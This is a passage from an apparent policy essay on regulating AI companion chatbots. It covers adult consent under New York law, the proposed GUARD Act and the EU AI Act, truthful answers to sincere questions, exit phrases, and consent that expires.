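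An operator that profits from attachment is a poor judge of whether its user still consents. Knox and colleagues compare this with giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. Gambling law offers a useful model for handling the same conflict. Many jurisdictions allow casinos but let gamblers ban themselves, and the casino must then refuse their money even if they change their minds that night. Profit is a reason to regulate how the operator obtains and keeps consent, but it doesn't by itself invalidate an adult's choice.

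### What adults may choose under current rules

| Rule | Minors | Adults | Notices an adult cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B and the 2025 companion law | A companion without the banned features | All the restricted features, after an age check | At the start, at most daily, and every three hours |
| GUARD Act bill | No companion | A companion, with an account and verified age | At the start of every conversation |
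| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | A companion, with notices children can understand | A companion that stays within the ban on harmful manipulation | By the first interaction, with reminders likely to be necessary |

New York's distinction between adults and minors has little to do with consent. The statute's text, as published by the State Senate, doesn't require an operator that has properly checked a user's age to ask whether an adult wants a companion that claims to feel lonely. The exception for adults covers the statute's entire list of restrictions, so the statute doesn't stop an operator from giving a verified adult a companion that encourages secrecy, although other laws may.

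The statute also voids any contract term that would waive liability for a breach or shift it to someone else in exchange for access, so an operator can't make a teenager or a parent sign away the protection. The clause protects adults less, because giving a verified adult these features isn't a breach and there is no liability to waive. New York's separate notice law still applies to adults and has no opt-out.

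Checking users' ages reduces their privacy. New York does not let operators rely on a user's own word that they are an adult, but until the state's detailed rules are in force, operators must offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them. The bill on the U.S. Senate site is more intrusive. It would require every companion user to have an account and operators to recheck ages periodically, but it would not require operators to ask whether adults still want the illusion.

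That bill also lacks an exception for fiction. A chatbot could not claim to be human or "otherwise respond deceptively" when a user asks, and the text doesn't distinguish a sincere question from a line in a detective story. A court might hold that a character's line isn't a claim by the chatbot, but a cautious operator would make the chatbot break character every time.

The European Commission recognizes exceptions to the duty to inform only when it is obvious that the system is an AI or when the law authorizes the system for fighting crime. Neither exception depends on what the user wants. Obviousness is judged by what an average member of the foreseeable audience would notice, so a provider can't rely on one user's knowledge, even if that user wrote the persona. EU law has lighter rules for deepfakes in evidently fictional works, but not for chatbots that play a character. Providers may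 still choose the form of notice, so in case E they can avoid spoiling the story by using a small permanent badge instead of a pop-up.

### Sincere questions and questions in play

A duty to answer sincere questions truthfully is the most useful protection for these users, because it lets them keep the fiction until they want to leave it. The duty needs to cover questions like "Do you actually miss me?" as well as "Are you human?", since companion users mostly know the answer to the second and are more likely to ask the first. An honest reply would be that the companion is a program and that there is no accepted evidence that it feels anything.

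A system can look for signs that a user has stopped role-playing. The user may ask a question that doesn't fit the scene, switch from the character's name to their own, or write "seriously" or "out of character." A real decision that depends on the answer is a stronger sign. Someone who asks whether the companion is real just before buying a train ticket to meet it should get a true answer, however romantic the story has been. So should anyone who asks again after a playful reply.

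The system will often be unsure whether a question is sincere, but a false answer to a sincere question is worse than an interrupted game. Let *p* be the probability that the question is sincere, *H* the harm of the false answer, and *C* the annoyance of the interruption. The system should tell the truth when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a false answer is 50 times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 1/51, so the system should answer truthfully even if it is only 2 percent sure that the user means the question. These numbers are illustrative, but with almost any plausible values, the system should break character in doubtful cases.

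A designer can also make the interruption less disruptive. The app could show the true answer in a plain line outside the character's messages and ask whether to continue the story, which would delay a novelist testing dialogue by a second or two.

### Exit phrases and consent that expires

An exit phrase is a word or command that ends the fiction, like the safe words people use in physical role-play. It removes the guesswork only if it works every time. Feng and colleagues also examined the code of twelve open-source companion and assistant projects, and found that code enforced some limits while others relied only on instructions to the model. One companion's program stops it from contacting the user after they say goodbye. An assistant's prompt merely asks the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, and the model may ignore it.

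A statute should require the operator's software to detect the exit phrase before it reaches the model, stop the character and display a fixed message. The software should also have to keep the character from mentioning the exit afterward. One companion that Feng and colleagues studied records the user's reactions to its messages as part of its history of the relationship. If a companion recorded an exit as a rejection, it could make the user feel guilty for leaving. A visible button would help people who have forgotten the phrase. None of these measures would help a user who no longer thinks of the conversation as fiction.

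Under expiring consent, an adult could turn off periodic reminders for 30 days at first, and then for perhaps 90 days at a time. The trials give some support for an early first renewal, because beliefs and attachment had shifted within four weeks, but the 90-day interval is a guess that regulators should revise as evidence arrives. The waiver could also lapse early if use rises sharply, because a user who has gone from three hours a week to twenty is no longer in the situation they agreed to.

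The request to renew should come from the app, not the character, which might plead. It should include something the user may not know, such as "You spent 19 hours here last week, up from 3 in March." People will click through some of these screens, but a rare message with a personal figure is more likely to be read than a daily sentence they know by heart. If the user doesn't answer, the reminders should return but the companion should stay, since deleting it would punish the user for missing a message.

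There are good reasons not to let users waive the first notice. It takes a few seconds to read, appears before the story begins, and may reach someone other than the person who consented, such as a child who picks up a parent's tablet. It also protects the operator by documenting that the user began with accurate information.

### The lonely companion and the unbroken character

In case C, an AI companion tells a user that it was lonely without them, and the user knows it is software. If the user is an adult who turned on a setting for emotional claims, the remark is a performance they requested, and there is little reason to prohibit it. New York law also allows the remark when the adult never asked for it. A better rule would keep such claims off until an adult turns them on, and would not allow claims tied to a payment under any setting.

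Newer designs make it harder to check a companion's claim that it was lonely while the user was away. Feng and colleagues describe a companion whose software wakes it during the user's absence and saves a note about that time, even if the companion chose to rest. Its operator could then produce a record of the afternoon in question. That record would prove that a program ran and wrote a note, but not that the companion felt lonely, so it shouldn't count as a basis for the claim.

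The 14-year-old in case C can't consent in New York, however well they understand the fiction, and a parent can't consent for them. Babel and colleagues would accept a guardian's consent. New York's position is more defensible for claims of loneliness, because a parent who agrees at the start won't read the conversations that follow. The limit of 18 is still somewhat arbitrary, since some 17-year-olds understand companions better than their parents do, but an operator can check age much more easily than understanding.

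In case E, New York, the EU and the GUARD Act bill would all still require some notice despite the adult's instruction. The app can show the notice outside the character's messages, so the companion never has to break character. None of these rules would make the operator ask for consent again months later, when the user depends on the companion far more. If consent expired, the operator would have to ask again, and the user could renew it.

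Suppose that before then the user cancels dinner with a friend to stay home with the companion, and late that night types, "Tell me the truth, do you love me?" The companion should answer, even though the instruction never to break character is still in force. The instruction in case E protects only a story, and the person who gave it is now asking for the truth. Ulysses, by contrast, told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas because he needed protection from the Sirens.
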